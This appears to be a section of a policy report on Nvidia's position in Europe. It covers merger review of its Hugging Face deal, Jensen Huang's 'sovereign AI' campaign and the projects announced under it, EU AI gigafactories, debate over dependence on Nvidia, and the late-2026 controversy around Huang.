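If the deal falls below both thresholds, the Commission will need a referral to review it. If a country used a call-in power to make the referral, it would raise the same legal question as the Run:ai case. A country that can review the deal under its ordinary merger rules could refer it without raising that question. Germany, for example, can review purchases worth more than €400 million if the company being bought has substantial operations there. The companies can also ask for a single EU review when at least three member states would otherwise examine a deal.

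As of early December 2026, the press had apparently not reported any EU filing or review. Companies often talk to the Commission for months before they formally notify a merger, so undisclosed talks may already be under way.

A review would be harder for Nvidia to pass than the 2024 review of its Run:ai purchase. The Commission approved that deal partly because the start-up was small and customers had alternatives. Hugging Face has 18 million users and hosts three million models, and Stanciuc describes it as the default starting point for many developers who work with open models. Nvidia could favour its own chips there without excluding anyone, for example by making models easier to run on its hardware or testing them on that hardware first. The Commission could rely on Nvidia's promise only if the promise were precise enough to enforce and someone checked how the platform treated other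 chips.

The US Justice Department is already asking similar questions. It wants to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm competitors, and whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department was reportedly also examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq agreement to avoid a merger review.

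France's competition authority is separately investigating Nvidia's conduct and said in July 2026 that the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority has previously raised concerns about the close ties between Nvidia's chips and CUDA. A ruling against Nvidia on that point would give the Commission a reason to doubt that Nvidia will keep Hugging Face neutral, though it would not block the purchase of the platform.

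## Nvidia's campaign for sovereign AI in Europe

Nvidia's most visible political work in Europe takes place mostly outside Brussels. Since 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted "sovereign AI" to heads of government and at trade fairs. This is the idea that each country or region should have its own AI infrastructure, data and models. The EU Transparency Register does not cover meetings with prime ministers about national policy.

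### The argument step by step

Huang uses claims about culture to argue that data centres are needed. The outline below follows *Nvidia's pitch for sovereign AI resonates with EU leaders*, a June 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, with the unstated steps added.

1. Each region has its own language, knowledge, history and culture.
2. AI models carry these with them, so a model built elsewhere serves a country less well than one built at home.
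3. Every country therefore needs to develop and own its AI.
4. Developing AI takes computing infrastructure, so every country needs its own infrastructure too.

"Every industrial revolution begins with infrastructure," Huang said in an announcement by Nvidia (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet. An AI data centre consists largely of GPUs, and Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data centre GPUs, according to estimates cited in SOMO's *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, so almost any country that accepts Huang's argument and builds AI data centres will buy from Nvidia.

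The third step does not follow from the second, because a country can adapt an existing open model to its language, which needs far less computing than training a new one. Huang himself recommended this in Paris in October 2026, when he said that open models can be cheaper to use and easier to adapt to different languages and local needs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main platform for such models. Nvidia's list of European projects includes both approaches. The Italian telecoms company Fastweb trained an Italian language model on its Nvidia supercomputer, while Norway's Telenor hosts a single translation service for more than 100 languages.

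Culture is also a poor reason for the fourth step, because a company could train an Italian model in Norway or Virginia. Control is a better reason. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, including for users in Europe, after an order from the US Department of Commerce. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). A European model in a European data centre would have stayed available. But the concern about American control applies to chips as well as models.

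### From Santa Clara to Berlin

Huang met Thierry Breton in Santa Clara in June 2023, the year Huang began to promote sovereign AI. The Commission did not yet have to publish minutes of meetings, so the public list does not show whether they discussed the idea.

In June 2025 Huang toured London, Paris and Berlin, and national leaders adopted much of his language. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced £1 billion for computing power so that Britain would be "an AI maker and not an AI taker". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called AI infrastructure "our fight for sovereignty". The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, described a planned AI cloud from Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom as an "important step" for digital sovereignty. Huang's pitch for sovereign AI suited the leaders' aims, but it may not have changed their minds, since European governments were already worried about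 their dependence on American technology companies.

Nvidia announced a long list of projects in Paris on 11 June 2025. The largest were these:

| Country | Partners | Announced hardware |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI, a developer of AI models | 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems in the first phase |
| United Kingdom | The cloud companies Nebius and Nscale | 14,000 Blackwell GPUs in the first phase |
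| Germany | Deutsche Telekom and others | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs for an industrial cloud |
| Italy | Domyn, a developer of AI models | A supercomputer with Grace Blackwell chips, number not given |
| Spain | The telecoms company Telefónica | Hundreds of GPUs in a pilot project |

The French figure is ambiguous because Nvidia refers to 18,000 "systems", while BNN Bloomberg reports 18,000 chips. If a system is a Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines two GPUs with a central processor, Mistral's first phase would have 36,000 GPUs.

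Nvidia's headline figure is even harder to interpret. It promised more than 3,000 exaflops of computing from the projects of Mistral, Nebius, Nscale and Domyn. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If all of this came from the 50,000 GPUs that the larger reading gives for France and Britain, each GPU would have to perform 60,000 trillion calculations per second, several times what one can. The total must include many chips that Nvidia did not itemise, perhaps for Domyn or for later phases. Nvidia also did not state the numerical precision it assumed, and a GPU does many more calculations per second with less precise numbers.

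Huang returned to Europe in October 2026. In Paris on 13 October, he said Nvidia would announce $2 billion in new European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year. He named four French start-ups that would receive funding: Doctolib (digital healthcare), Genesis AI (robotics), Pigment (business planning software) and Entalpic (new materials). In Berlin on 19 October, he presented a partnership between the German government, Nvidia and a group of German companies to provide AI capacity for industry, according to a photo caption in Orton (2026), *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. He also had a warning for his hosts, according to the title of Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026).

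Two days later he addressed about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at Nvidia's conference in Berlin. He showed a modular data centre, delivered in a box like a shipping container, which he said would cut the time to set up a site from months to days. McHugh (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* that protesters briefly interrupted him with a banner urging him to "clean up" his business.

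### Announced, bought and built

An announced data centre still needs money, chips, a building and electricity. Nvidia's announcement labels its statements about European projects as forward-looking, meaning that the results may differ from those statements.

There is some evidence of progress at Mistral. The company reportedly took on $830 million in new debt to buy more than 13,000 Nvidia chips, according to SOMO, compared with the just over $1 billion it had raised in total by June 2025. By October 2026 Nvidia was supplying chips for Mistral's data centres. This does not show that the first phase is complete, however, and the 13,000 chips may not all be part of it. Progress on the German cloud and the British sites should be measured by how many GPUs the operators report as running, not how many Nvidia announced.

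Huang said in Berlin that Nvidia had invested $10 billion in European start-ups and partners over the past year. Eight days earlier, he had spoken of $8 billion invested and $2 billion to come. He had probably added the new deals to the old total, in which case the $10 billion includes money that Nvidia had only just committed.

Much of this money buys shares in young companies rather than infrastructure, and some of those companies then buy Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a start-up that spends $60 million of it on Nvidia hardware. SOMO puts Nvidia's gross profit margin at over 70%. At 70%, the hardware would cost Nvidia $18 million to supply, so Nvidia would have acquired a $100 million stake for a net $58 million and could report $60 million in sales. The closest European example is Mistral, in which Nvidia invested three times between 2021 and 2025. The pattern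 fits Doctolib or Pigment less well, since they sell software and may never need many GPUs.

### The AI gigafactories

AI gigafactories are very large computing sites that the EU wants to build with public and private money. In February 2025 it announced plans for four, at a cost of $20 billion, to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. Pascal Brier of the French consultancy Capgemini, a partner of both Nvidia and Mistral, said large American cloud companies were spending $10 billion to $15 billion a quarter on infrastructure, a rate at which one company would spend $20 billion in four to six months.

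In June 2025, when the gigafactories were still only planned, an EU official told Reuters that Huang had promised the Commission to allocate some chip production to Europe for them. The official gave no number, price or delivery date, but the promise is still valuable when chips are scarce. Nvidia was in the unusual position of discussing supply with the Commission before the sites existed, while being the company that would probably gain most from the programme.

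This counts as lobbying if Huang was trying to influence the programme's design, but not if he was only answering a specific request for information about supply.

Mistral's loan allows a rough estimate of Nvidia's potential sales. The loan was $830 million for 13,000 chips, or about $64,000 each. At that price, $5 billion would buy about 78,000 chips, but the real number would be lower because the budget must also cover buildings, cooling and power connections. Later Commission documents may have changed the number of sites or the budget, so a current estimate should start from the official calls for proposals, which also set out who selects the sites, and from any awards.

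### Does sovereign AI deepen dependence?

SOMO, the Dutch research centre that opposed the Run:ai purchase, argues that Europe could develop its own models and cloud services and still depend on Nvidia's technology to run them. It cites Nvidia's projects with Deutsche Telekom and Mistral as examples. SOMO believes public money should reduce this dependence instead of making it permanent.

Huang's statements in the United States support this objection. He has argued that Washington should allow plentiful exports of AI chips to keep the world dependent on American technology, according to Reuters reporting in EUalive's *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal*. Nvidia tells European leaders that its chips will make them sovereign. Both claims can be true only if sovereignty means control over models and data but not hardware.

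The seriousness of this dependence varies with the threat. The United States already restricts exports of Nvidia's chips to China, and a similar order against Europe would stop new deliveries. GPUs already installed in European data centres would keep running, whereas an American company can immediately withdraw a model it hosts. Owning Nvidia hardware therefore protects Europe better than renting American AI services, at least until the hardware needs replacing.

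Dependence on Nvidia's software builds gradually. Each new Nvidia site in Europe gives more developers a reason to write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, which makes it more expensive to change supplier later. Dependence is also expensive because more than €70 of every €100 that Nvidia receives for its products is gross profit.

SOMO adds that Nvidia is buying into companies that might have offered an alternative. In September 2025 it invested $5 billion in Intel for a stake of roughly 4%, and its agreement with Groq gave it access to a rival chip design. SOMO cites Arm, which licenses processor designs, as a counterexample. Nvidia dropped its $40 billion purchase of Arm in February 2022 after the Commission opened an in-depth investigation and the US Federal Trade Commission sued, and Arm has grown since. The case shows that regulators can keep a company independent, but not that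 they can create a European maker of AI chips.

One reply to SOMO is that Europe has no supplier comparable to Nvidia, and the nearest competitors, AMD and Intel, are also American. SOMO accepts that the EU relies on other countries for most advanced chips. McHugh reported that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75%. "The big bottleneck is compute," said Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, president of the investment firm General Catalyst. Her firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in cheap, plentiful computing, but Europe does lack computing capacity. If Europe waited for its own chips, its developers would spend years renting capacity from American cloud companies, many of whose chips also come from Nvidia.

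Even with more GPUs, Europe would still face expensive electricity, and data centres already account for 3% of EU electricity demand. Brier expects a gap with the United States to remain whatever Europe does. He noted that businesses tend to combine Mistral's models with American ones, saying "it's Mistral and the rest".

The reply is a convincing case for buying Nvidia's chips over the next few years, but not for accepting whatever terms Nvidia offers. A public buyer could require software that also runs on other chips, or reserve part of a later order for another supplier. This would be less convenient and might reduce performance. *The AI Storm*, a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, takes a similar middle course. It recommends that Europe give priority to its industrial strengths while investing at every level of AI technology to reduce its dependencies.

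SOMO also says that many other ways of developing AI would need fewer chips. If so, Europe's shortage of computing power matters less than Huang suggests. But this is the weakest part of SOMO's case, because it doesn't name any of these methods or estimate how many chips they would save.

### The November 2026 controversy

On 8 November 2026, less than three weeks after the Berlin conference, Nvidia's board said it would investigate Huang's relationship with an executive who had worked for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials reportedly believed that she was a Chinese spy. Three days later *The New York Times* said he had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. He resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim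 Leader*).

The security concern covers chips as well as secrets. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating whether it smuggled some of it into China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful, and Beijing denies that the woman has links to Chinese intelligence. Huang admitted the affair before a Senate committee on 3 December. He said he did not believe he had given her sensitive information and had not known her to be a spy. The smuggling and spying allegations remain unproven.

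On 10 November, before Huang resigned, Virkkunen said the EU should work on AI technologies only with very trusted partners, according to Money.pl's *Bruksela reaguje na skandal wokół szefa Nvidii* (2026). The article presented the remark as Brussels' reaction to the scandal, but as reported it is a general principle and not a decision about Nvidia. The principle is also difficult to apply to Nvidia, which has over 90% of the market, because buyers who lose trust in it have few alternatives.

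In response, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, as Euronews reported in *Nvidia sets up committee to oversee national security and export controls* (2026), and began looking for a chief compliance officer. On 23 November the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candour and that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident his return posed no security risk. The board reinstated him before it had the findings of the independent directors' investigation, which was to continue.

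President Donald Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before. Vice President JD Vance had also phoned Nvidia's board to urge Huang's return, according to the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cited in Curi (2026), *Willful blindness*. This may matter more to European governments than the affair. It shows that the White House is willing to intervene in how the company is run, though not that Washington would use Nvidia's chips to put pressure on Europe.

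Members of Congress from both parties were unimpressed by Huang's testimony. After a 12-hour interview on 1 December, the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Nvidia "does not take national security considerations seriously". Two days later Huang told the Senate committee he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. Nvidia said his testimony made clear that the company complied with export law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, called for tougher controls, and her party takes over Congress in January 2027. New rules would target China, but checks on resale through third countries could also affect European cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.
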